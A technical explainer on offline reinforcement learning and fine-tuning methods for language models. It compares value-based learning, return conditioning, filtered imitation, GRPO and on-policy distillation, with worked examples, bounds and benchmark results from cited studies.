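$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\bar\theta}(s', b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $b$ is any action available there, and $\gamma$ is a number at or just below 1, where values below 1 make later rewards count for less. $Q_{\bar\theta}$ is a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the target from changing too fast. The loss is the squared difference between $y$ and the current estimate $Q_\theta(s,a)$, averaged over the recorded steps. The estimates for final actions become accurate first, then those for the actions before them, and so on back to the start. An action that led to a good position gets full credit for it, even if the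 recorded attempt later failed.

The maximum in this formula tends to pick overestimates. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.5 and the network's estimates are off by about 0.1 in random directions. The highest estimate will be about 0.65, and training passes that error back to earlier steps. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) explains that an offline method keeps choosing the actions with the highest estimates but can't collect the new experience that would show those estimates are too high.

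Most offline methods deal with this by being pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two popular versions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for those actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates unseen actions, and estimates something close to the best value among the recorded ones. ILQL, the critic from the dialogue experiments in the last section, adapts IQL to language.

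After learning a Q-function, the developer still needs a policy. One option is to make each action's probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ favours high-value actions more strongly. Another is to imitate the data but use the values to drop or down-weight single actions, as *VLM Q-Learning* does. This is still supervised training, but it filters individual steps instead of whole attempts.

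### A lucky gamble beats a safe bet

Suppose a safe action always scores 0.9, while a gamble scores 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The old policy chooses each equally often, and the developer records 1,000 rollouts, 500 of each. About 50 of the gambles score 1, and those 50 are the top 5% of all rollouts. A model that imitates them always gambles and scores 0.1 on average, whereas the old policy averaged 0.5.

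A value-based method averages the returns of each action, gets 0.9 for the safe action and 0.1 for the gamble, and chooses the safe one. The imitator would do no better with a million rollouts, because its top 5% would still consist of winning gambles. Repeating the cycle wouldn't help either, since the new policy never takes the safe action.

A return-conditioned model fails in the same way if the developer requests a return of 1, but requesting 0.9 fixes it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a case that no requested return can fix. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but the old policy chooses it only 10% of the time, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and the old policy chooses it 90% of the time. Successes from each action then make up 9% of all rollouts. A model that imitates successes therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts,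 though always picking the good action would succeed in 90%. Repeatedly filtering fresh samples would help, as with the two levers earlier, but a fixed dataset doesn't allow new samples.

### Two half-good attempts

An agent has two independent errands, each worth one point, and returns to the same spot between them. The dataset contains two attempts.

| Attempt | First errand | Second errand | Return |
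|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Combining the first half of A with the second half of B would earn 2. Joining parts of trajectories like this is called *stitching*, and temporal-difference learning does it automatically. Attempt B shows that the midpoint is worth 1 if the agent acts well from there, so A's first action is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and B's is worth 0 + 1 = 1. The agent then takes A's first action and B's second.

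Filtering can't separate the attempts because they have the same score. An imitator whose only input is the current state combines halves of the two attempts at random and earns 1 on average. A return-conditioned model given a target of 1 does no better. If it completes the first errand, the software lowers the target to 0, and the model then fails the second errand, as in attempt A. No attempt in the data earns 2, so the result of setting that target depends on how the network generalises.

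Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this generalisation with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. Some recorded trajectories went up from the start without reaching the goal, and others reached it from the left side. A plain return-conditioned network did almost as well as value-based methods. The Decision Transformer, which also takes the history as input, failed completely because no recorded trajectory went from the start to the goal.

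The plain network's success depended little on the requested return. It had copied the usual behaviour until it reached a place from which recorded trajectories led to the goal. When the researchers added trajectories that went right from the start, the usual behaviour led away from the goal, and the plain network failed too. One of the two value-based methods also failed, probably because of unstable training and a term that kept it close to the recorded behaviour.

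### When good trajectories are too rare

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each correct step earns a point, and the old policy gets each step right half the time. A perfect attempt appears about once in a million. But if earlier actions don't change the situation at later steps, 100 attempts contain about 50 examples of every correct action, which is plenty to estimate the value of each action. Imitating about the top 5% of attempts still helps, since they have about 14 or 15 correct steps. But the developer has to find a perfect attempt before imitating it, and each additional step doubles the number of attempts this takes.

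Selecting trajectories by return can also favor the worse action, even in a deterministic environment. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first action leads to one of two states. In each state, one action is rewarded, and the rewards end the first time the policy picks anything else. The better state gives a reward of 1 per step, but the old policy picks the rewarded action there only 10% of the time. The worse state gives 0.5 per step, and the old policy picks the rewarded action half the time.

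A total reward of 3 requires three rewarded actions in the better place, with probability $0.1^3$, or six in the worse place, with probability $0.5^6$. A trajectory with that total is therefore about 16 times as likely to have gone to the worse place. Only a total above half the number of steps $H$, which the worse place can't produce, indicates the better one. Such a total appears at most about once in $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, or once in ten billion for a 20-step task. A value-based method only needs data that includes the rewarded action in the better place, which appears in about one trajectory in 20.

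### What the theorem guarantees

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how far a return-conditioned model can fall short of the return it is asked for, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit. Let $f(s)$ be the return requested in state $s$, $s_1$ the starting state and $H$ the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the old policy earns exactly the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
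2. **Near determinism.** At every step, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most $\epsilon$.
3. **Consistency.** The request falls by the reward received, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$.

The expected return $J(\pi_f)$ of the resulting policy then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the policy achieves the return the developer requests, so it is optimal if the request is the best possible return. When the environment is random, the shortfall can grow as the requested return becomes rarer. In the gamble, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha_f = 0.05$ and $H = 1$, so the bound on the shortfall is 2.2. Returns can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The actual shortfall is 0.9.

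For an agent whose only reward is a pass-or-fail score at the end, the same proof gives $H$ in place of $H^2$, because the return never exceeds 1. Suppose the agent makes 20 tool calls and each behaves unusually once in 1,000 times. If the old policy succeeds on 10% of attempts, the shortfall is at most 0.24, so the new policy succeeds at least 76% of the time. If the old policy succeeds on 1% of attempts, the bound is about 2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 1. The bound grows as success becomes rarer because luck can explain a larger share of the successes.

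The result for imitating the top fraction $\rho$ of trajectories is nearly the same. It sets a minimum for the imitator's expected return:

$$J(\pi_\rho) \ge g_\rho - \epsilon H^2\left(2 + \frac{1}{\alpha_\rho}\right)$$

Here $g_\rho$ is the lowest return among the trajectories kept for training, and $\alpha_\rho$ is the smallest share of trajectories from any starting state that reach it. No consistency assumption is necessary, because the method doesn't use a target. In a deterministic task, the imitator's average return is therefore at least $g_\rho$. But the imitator learns from only a fraction $\rho$ of the data, and $\rho$ may have to shrink exponentially with the length of the task for it to compete with the best policy.

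### Which of these failures affect language models?

Writing a token always has the same effect on the text, so luck enters only when something outside the model responds.

Stitching also works differently in text, because the state is the entire text so far and only one path leads to each state. Two different texts never arrive at the same state the way the two errand attempts did. Any complete answer that a value-based method could assemble from recorded steps is already in the data as a whole trajectory. On a single maths problem with a reliable checker, exact value learning therefore can't beat imitating the best recorded attempt. To gain anything, the network has to treat two differently worded partial solutions as equivalent when they have reached the same point.

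Value-based methods lose their coverage advantage over imitation on hard problems where the dataset has no successful attempts, unless they can generalise from other problems. Rawat describes a proof by Zanette that uses a branching tree with one good leaf. A dataset that misses this leaf contains no information about which first step is right, so any offline method may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

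Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of generalisation in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* They trained agents to carry boxes between adjacent quarters of a grid, then asked them to carry boxes to the diagonal quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference method was nearly perfect, while Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the temporal-difference method's success rate fell to 0%, often because it carried one box ahead of the others and reached arrangements it had never seen.

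In a second test, agents that had trained with one of three boxes already in place had to move all three. Performance now dropped only slightly more for most of the Monte Carlo methods than for the temporal-difference ones, and enlarging the network helped more than changing the method. This suggests that a large model can do some stitching through generalisation alone. But all these agents learned values and collected fresh data in a small grid world, so the result is only indirect evidence about imitating trajectories of text.

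Luck is a more practical concern for agents. Hong and colleagues point out that a user's reply in a dialogue may be unpredictable. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to operate Android phones, where pop-ups appear without warning and web pages sometimes load only partly. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had completed its task. If a judge's verdicts on the same attempt vary, some of the best-scoring attempts will be bad ones that it passed by chance. Averaging several verdicts on each attempt reduces this problem, but it doesn't correct errors the judge makes every time.

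Tree search can also use averages, if the developer picks a step by its node's average value instead of the best leaf below it. If a search tries the safe action and the gamble ten times each, there is a 65% chance that at least one gamble wins, which puts the best leaf under the gamble. After 50 tries each, the chance is over 99%. More search makes the best leaf a worse guide, while the gamble's average settles near 0.1, well below the safe action's 0.9.

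Averaging the scores of attempts below a node reduces the effect of luck only if the search repeats the chance event. If the search stores a tool's first response and reuses it, every attempt below that node depends on the same lucky or unlucky response. Averaging also gives low scores to correct steps from which the model often fails to continue correctly. When a proof checker can confirm the one attempt that succeeded, it is better to use the best leaf than the average.

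### Repairs

*You Can't Count on Luck* applies averaging to return-conditioned models. Its method, ESPER, trains a network to group trajectories without using information about chance events. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the simplest case, all trajectories that took the same action form one group, so a winning gamble gets the label 0.1. The paper tested ESPER on a gambling task and two games, with the best possible expected return scaled to 1.

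| Task | Conditioning on the return | CQL | Conditioning on the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile game | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL, the value-based method, solved the gambling task but did worse than plain return conditioning on Connect Four. Estimating values protects against luck in principle, but a network can still estimate them badly.

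To enable stitching, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the rule that the requested return must fall by each reward received. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, they instead request, at every step, the highest return that any recorded trajectory earned from the current state. At the midpoint between the errands this is 1, whatever happened earlier, so the model always completes the second errand. At the start it is also 1, and both attempts earned it, so the model still picks the first action at random and earns 1.5 on average. They also prove that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support.

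Over nine simulated-robot datasets, the basic version scored a total of 602, while ordinary return conditioning with three fixed targets scored 491 to 524. QT, which uses Q-values, scored 808. On medium-sized mazes that require a lot of stitching, both the new method and ordinary return conditioning scored below 1 out of 100. The repair also worsens the problem of luck, because the highest recorded return in the gamble is 1, so the model would gamble every time.

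Hong and colleagues bring value learning closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Standard Q-learning adds a new output layer to a language model and trains it from scratch, which discards what the model already knows about likely tokens. Q-SFT uses the token probabilities themselves to store the values. Its loss is a weighted cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[w \log p_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{a'\neq a}\log p_\theta(a' \mid s)\right], \qquad w = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a' \mid s')}{\pi_0(a' \mid s')}$$

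Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible tokens, $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the data, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a recorded token has value $w = 1$, the loss is the same as in SFT. If its value is lower, part of the weight goes to all the other tokens. The learned probability ends up near $w\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$, so a token with value 0.4 that $\pi_0$ chose half the time gets a probability of about 0.2. Dividing by $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ recovers the value. To produce text, the system multiplies the probabilities under $\pi_0$ by $e^{\beta p_\theta(a \mid s)}$.

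The tests used small language models that are now old (GPT-2 with 345 million parameters for text, LLaVA-1.6 for images). The table gives the average success rate over the six types of task in ALFWorld, the simulated household.

| Method | Chess | Wordle | Twenty questions | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all the data | 0.11 | −3.81 | −17.3 | 0.55 | 14% |
| Earlier value-based method | 0.09 | −2.08 | −14.2 | 0.57 | 10% |
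| Q-SFT | 0.15 | −2.11 | −13.1 | 0.63 | 22% |

The earlier method is ILQL, except on WebShop, where it is an offline version of ArCHer. Q-SFT scored highest on every task except Wordle, where it practically tied. However, the SFT model imitated every trajectory, and in ALFWorld only 34% of them succeeded. Hong and colleagues argue that filtering would waste the information in low-scoring trajectories, but these comparisons don't include a filtered model. The comparisons show that Q-SFT beats a model that imitates every trajectory, which is much easier than beating one that imitates only the best.

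Bai and colleagues combine value estimates with imitation in Digi-Q. Training a large model with temporal-difference learning can be unstable, so they first fine-tune it to detect which actions change the screen, then freeze it and train a small value network on its internal features. For each recorded screen, they sample several actions from the policy, use the value network to rank them by expected return, and train the policy to imitate the top one. This applies best-of-*n* to single actions and needs no new phone sessions. Digi-Q improved on the best earlier offline method by a relative 21.2%.

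### When offline reinforcement learning is worth the trouble

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares value-based methods with imitation in theory and in practice. It proves that when the data come from a perfect expert and the task has no special structure, no offline method can improve on imitation in the worst case. Value-based methods can do better if only a few states are critical, meaning that most states have many good actions. For example, a robot has to be precise when it grips an object but can approach it in many ways. The same may hold for text, where a few tokens determine how a problem is solved and the rest affect only the phrasing.

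Noisy data can give value-based methods a larger advantage. If the data include mistakes but also cover the states that a good policy visits, the error bound for a pessimistic value-based method grows with $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for imitation grows with $H$, even when the imitator has expert data or filters out bad trajectories. The mistakes are useful because they show what happens off the expert's path and how to get back.

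On three simulated robot-arm tasks, CQL succeeded 86%, 90% and 92% of the time when trained on a noisy expert's attempts, including failures. A policy trained to imitate the same amount of clean expert data succeeded 15%, 17% and 33% of the time.

These gains depend on careful tuning. In another test, Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with imitation using expert data on 11 tasks. Untuned CQL won on one task and lost on nine. After they adjusted the network to reduce over- and underfitting, using only the recorded data, CQL won on eight and lost on two.

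Rawat gives a case in which the simpler methods win even though demand is random. A simulated shop has 20 periods to sell perishable stock, and the recorded prices are already close to optimal. Imitating all the data earned 96.8% of the optimum and return conditioning earned 97.0%, while CQL earned 92.6% and Q-learning without pessimism earned only 24.7%. When 90% of the recorded prices were random, return conditioning fell to 86%, while CQL stayed near 92%. Imitating all the data still earned at least 95%, because the most common price in each situation remained good.

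## How does it compare with online reinforcement learning?

An offline method learns only from the attempts in its dataset. *Online reinforcement learning* samples new attempts from the current policy throughout training, so a policy that drifts towards a bad action soon samples that action and gets a low score for it. This requires the developer to keep generating and scoring text until training ends.

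The usual online method for training language models with a verifier is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train DeepSeek-R1. Like rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), it begins by sampling several attempts at each prompt and scoring them.

### What GRPO does with a group of attempts

Suppose the current policy makes $G$ attempts at a prompt, with scores $r_1$ to $r_G$. GRPO gives attempt $i$ an *advantage*, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

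$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. In the basic version, training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the model in training divided by the probability under the model that sampled it. The clipping comes from PPO. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once training has raised the probability of a token in a successful attempt by 20%, that batch stops pushing it up.

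At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. The gradient is then the same as in SFT, apart from the length scaling, except that each attempt counts in proportion to its advantage. In RFT every success has a weight of 1 and every failure a weight of 0. With eight attempts and a pass-or-fail score, the weights compare like this:

| Successes out of 8 | GRPO: each success | GRPO: each failure | GRPO: all successes together | RFT: all successes together |
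|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 8 |

GRPO gives failed attempts negative weights, so training makes them less likely. A prompt has no effect in GRPO if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, whereas RFT keeps training on all eight successes at a prompt the model has already mastered. GRPO also gives a prompt with one success the same total weight as a prompt with seven, while RFT gives the easier prompt seven times as much.

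The remaining difference is when sampling happens. GRPO draws a new batch every step or every few steps, while RFT samples once, or once per round. With GRPO, a prompt that yields no successes early in training can therefore start to yield some later.

### Training on successes alone, with fresh samples

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the failed attempts contribute when both methods use fresh samples. In each iteration they drew 1,024 maths problems from a set of about 860,000 and sampled four attempts at each. RAFT fine-tuned the current model on the correct attempts only. RAFT++ did the same with GRPO's probability ratio and clipping added to the loss. They also ran Reinforce, the simplest online method, which weights each attempt by its score (1 or −1). The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

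| Method | What it trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | successes | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | successes | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | all attempts | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | all attempts | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | all attempts | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | prompts with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO on both. On the Qwen model, it closed nearly all of the gap between plain RAFT and GRPO without using failures. It did so with a clipped importance ratio, which corrects for samples that go slightly stale when the model makes several updates on one batch. Without clipping, the ratio did worse than plain RAFT.

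GRPO looks slightly better in the training curves than in the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed sharply, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, fell much faster under RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues think this caused the slowdown, because a low-entropy policy rarely produces new lines of reasoning. To check this, they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 on the Llama model so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. Entropy held steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

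They also tested which part of GRPO makes it better than Reinforce. Dropping prompts where every attempt failed gave the largest gain. Dropping prompts where every attempt succeeded helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. Reinforce gives all four attempts at a failed prompt a weight of −1, which makes those answers less likely without favoring any particular alternative. Reinforce-Rej, which drops prompts where the attempts all failed or all succeeded, matched GRPO.

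This explanation fits poorly with the finding that subtracting the group's mean score did not improve on Reinforce, since the subtraction also gives zero weight to every attempt at a prompt when all of them fail. Either way, ignoring such prompts can't give GRPO an edge over RFT, because RFT ignores them too.

### One draw of samples against 300

Chaudhry compared GRPO with the plain form of RFT, in which all the samples come from the starting model. In the synthetic task, the model had to take a range of integers, apply a series of filters and transformations, and report a count, median or similar statistic. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

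The comparison used three sets of prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" 73 from the mixed set that the starting model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. On the first two sets, each method had 19,200 rollouts. RFT drew them all at the start, 192 per prompt, while GRPO drew 64 at each of 300 steps. RFT's learning rate and number of epochs were tuned in 27 trial runs, while GRPO used a recipe from earlier work with no tuning.

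The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems for a single greedy answer and for random samples. It also gives pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 samples, for the first 100 problems.

| Model | Greedy | Sampled | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
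| RFT, curated, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed and 10.9 on the curated. A single round of RFT hardly changed greedy accuracy. It raised sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points, but this gain may be mostly due to formatting. In a control run, Chaudhry used GRPO to reward the model for explicitly stating any answer, right or wrong, before it reached the length limit, and sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%.

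Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of them, the single-round RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. We would expect a difference here from the weights in the first table. A third of the mixed prompts were hard, but successes on them made up only about 7% of RFT's training data. GRPO gives each of those rare successes a large weight and stops updating on prompts the model has mastered. The share of groups with eight identical scores rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

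Chaudhry predicted before any training that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it used only the curated prompts. Instead, RFT on the curated prompts scored 2.7 points lower than RFT on the full mixed set. This suggests that prompt selection doesn't explain all of GRPO's advantage, though curation did little to correct the imbalance. Only 14 of the 73 curated prompts were hard, and the number of training examples from each prompt still depended on how often the starting model solved it. Capping the number of examples per prompt, as Singh and colleagues did at ten, would be a better test.

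Sampling from the latest model in each of three rounds of RFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That figure is rough, because this run also trained on more examples for more steps, and evaluating the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The other 7.7 points could come from learning from failures, the weighting, 300 refreshes instead of three, a higher learning rate or the extra rollouts GRPO had on this set, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

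No trained model beat the starting model at pass@64. With only 100 problems, the differences are one to four problems, and those between GRPO and the starting model are within sampling error. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The GRPO models also wrote longer answers and more often hit the length limit, which was scored as a failure. Even if every RFT answer that hit the limit were counted as right and every such GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, the GRPO models hit the limit 20% to 55% of the time, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results.

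RFT didn't reliably use less compute, either. Three training runs on the mixed prompts took a total of 7.0 GPU-hours with RFT and 27.1 with GRPO, but three on the easy prompts took 21.3 with RFT and 15.5 with GRPO. RFT's figures exclude the initial sampling and the tuning runs.

These results come from one synthetic task and one small model, with three runs per method. Chaudhry added the comparisons on the easy and mixed prompts, and the repeated rounds of RFT, after seeing the first test results. The paper concludes that GRPO beats this version of RFT at this budget, which leaves open how GRPO would compare with filtered fine-tuning in general.

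### Why the 2024 comparison came out differently

Havrilla and colleagues had found expert iteration slightly ahead of PPO on grade-school maths. Several things separate that result from Chaudhry's.

In the 2024 study, expert iteration used about ten times as many rollouts as PPO. With its budget cut to PPO's level, it lost a few points, about as much as its lead. The baseline was also different. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, PPO did no better than plain RAFT on the Qwen model and 3.8 points worse than GRPO, so PPO is easier to beat than GRPO.

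Imitation had more to learn from in Havrilla and colleagues' study, which used thousands of questions and a model already trained on human solutions. Chaudhry's RFT trained for several epochs on the successes from at most 100 prompts, which risks overfitting. Tuning can't explain Chaudhry's result, because only RFT was tuned.

How often the model generates new training samples explains part of the pattern. Filtered training nearly matches GRPO when it resamples at every iteration, scores 8 to 11 points lower when it samples once, and falls in between with three rounds. But expert iteration did well in 2024 with only two rounds, so a large and varied set of prompts can probably make up for using samples from an older version of the model.

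The length of training affects the comparison because imitation learns faster at first. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, imitation slowed after roughly 400,000 rollouts, far more than the 60,000 at which PPO peaked in the 2024 experiments. Chaudhry's GRPO runs had only 19,200 rollouts but returned to each mixed prompt about 24 times, whereas 100 iterations over Xiong's 860,000 problems leave most of them unseen. Repeated visits suit GRPO because it adjusts the weight given to each rollout as the model improves on a prompt, while a fixed set of successes becomes increasingly outdated.

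### Before and between stages of reinforcement learning

Developers seldom have to choose only one method. GRPO gets no signal from a prompt the model never solves, so many pipelines begin with imitation to raise the success rate and teach the model the expected format. *Zephyrus-R1* sets up a comparison of three versions of its weather agent: RFT alone, reinforcement learning alone, and one followed by the other. Before any training, the smaller of its two models (4 billion parameters) earned full credit with the required tool on 31.7% of rollouts, and the larger (27 billion) on 55.0%. The smaller model therefore has fewer successful rollouts to imitate, even though it needs more improvement.

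Successful trajectories can also come from reinforcement learning. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes running preliminary reinforcement learning and adding the successful trajectories to the SFT data used before the main reinforcement learning run.

DeepSeek-R1 had a rejection-sampling stage between two stages of reinforcement learning, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* follows that design. Its developers regard reinforcement learning as good at improving reasoning but inefficient for extending it to many tasks. They therefore used the model from the first reinforcement learning stage to generate about a million filtered examples, trained a model on them, and started the second reinforcement learning stage from that model.

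### Agents, where each attempt is expensive

Online training is slower and more expensive for agents because each rollout calls real tools. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 50 steps of GRPO for a web research agent cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They trained their own 8-billion-parameter agent entirely offline, first on 33,000 filtered trajectories from stronger models and then on preference pairs. It scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese, slightly above the 25.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter agent trained online.

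They conclude that online reinforcement learning is not essential for such agents, but results from the other systems in their comparison are mixed. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter agent, WebSailor-v2, from 28.3 to 44.1 on the same benchmark, but barely changed that of a 9-billion-parameter one, DeepDive (15.7 before, 15.1 after). Offline training clearly performs well for the resources it uses, but the WebSailor-v2 result suggests that it can fall well short of what an agent could achieve with reinforcement learning.

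Filtering also discards a large share of an agent's attempts, which take a lot of compute to generate. *Marathoner* (2026) ran a strong model, Kimi K3, on 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. Of up to 159,000 attempts, it kept the 40,820 that succeeded to train a much smaller model.

Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *PROOF-Gen*, point out that this waste recurs when companies regenerate their training data, as some do daily or weekly, because the same hard tasks drop out each time. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, their teacher model failed 57% of attempts. Two thirds of the failures were near-misses, in which most of the tool calls were right but one decisive error caused the failure.

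Their method has another model read each failed attempt and the feedback on it, then write guidance for that task. The teacher tries again with the guidance until it passes, and the developers delete the guidance before training. This recovered 93% of the failed tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on both the recovered and ordinary successes went from a 13.2% success rate to 52.9%. This gain doesn't show how much the recovered attempts added, since ordinary successes alone would also have helped. Ta and colleagues report that the on-device model's rate of completing the user's goal rose by 1.5 points in a product already in use.

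The method resembles the hints in STaR, which Singh and colleagues found led to more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. An agent's attempt has to work in the environment, which is harder to achieve with wrong reasoning than a correct final number. But the student may still learn to take steps that its own context doesn't justify, because the justification was in the deleted guidance.

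### Merging specialists

Many developers now train a separate expert for each domain and combine the experts afterwards. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), they do this because skills from one stage of reinforcement learning tend to decay during the next. RFT is a simple way to combine the experts. Each expert generates attempts in its own domain, a verifier filters them, and one model learns from the successful attempts of all the experts.

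*MintAct* (2026) does this for an agent that uses phones, desktop computers, websites and visual tools. A judge model kept about 90,000 of the experts' trajectories, ranging from 7,000 for the web to 37,800 for phones. Training drew equally on the four domains so that the largest would not dominate.

The main alternative is *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own attempts, and a teacher scores every token. In the version that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

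$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is the prompt plus everything the student has written before that token.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is about −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and about +0.6 when the teacher gives it 0.9. The student therefore gets feedback on each token of its own mistakes, whereas GRPO gives one score to the whole attempt and RFT's data contains no mistakes. However, the developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, while RFT requires only the teacher's text.

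The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, compares the two methods by using each to merge four recommendation experts trained with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of relevant items that appear among 64 recommendations when the model reasons before recommending.

| Domain | One GRPO run on all domains | Separate experts | Merged by RFT | Merged by on-policy distillation |
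|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Products | 3.79 | 3.87 | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| Advertisements | 5.86 | 7.39 | 7.50 | 7.19 |
| Live streams | 16.03 | 18.62 | 18.35 | 18.89 |

Both merged models beat the single run on all four domains, and RFT beat distillation on three of them. RFT's gains over the single run were small or absent for the top recommendation and grew with the length of the list. The developers suggest that filtering for correct recommendations helps because they are so rare, while distillation also copies unproductive reasoning.

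Large open-weight models merge their experts in several ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains its experts with SFT and GRPO and merges them by on-policy distillation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also use on-policy distillation, while Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 use SFT on the experts' trajectories. *K2-Horizon* (2026) combines the weights of five experts directly, then adds a round of SFT to fix the gaps its developers found.

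### What on-policy distillation costs

Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that on-policy distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The model had already trained on 400,000 examples from a stronger model. By the company's extrapolation, SFT would have needed about two million examples to reach 70%. That would have taken 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the examples already existed, and about 30 times as much if the developer had to generate them.

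Distillation looks equally good when compared with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from Qwen3's developers in which distillation scored 74.4% using 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning scored 67.6% using 17,920. A single update takes about the same compute in both. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) counts two forward passes and one backward pass for each method, with distillation needing slightly more compute when the teacher is larger than the student. Distillation uses less compute overall because it needs far fewer updates. But it requires a teacher that has already been trained. When the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, distillation can copy what that training found using little compute, but it can't replace the training.

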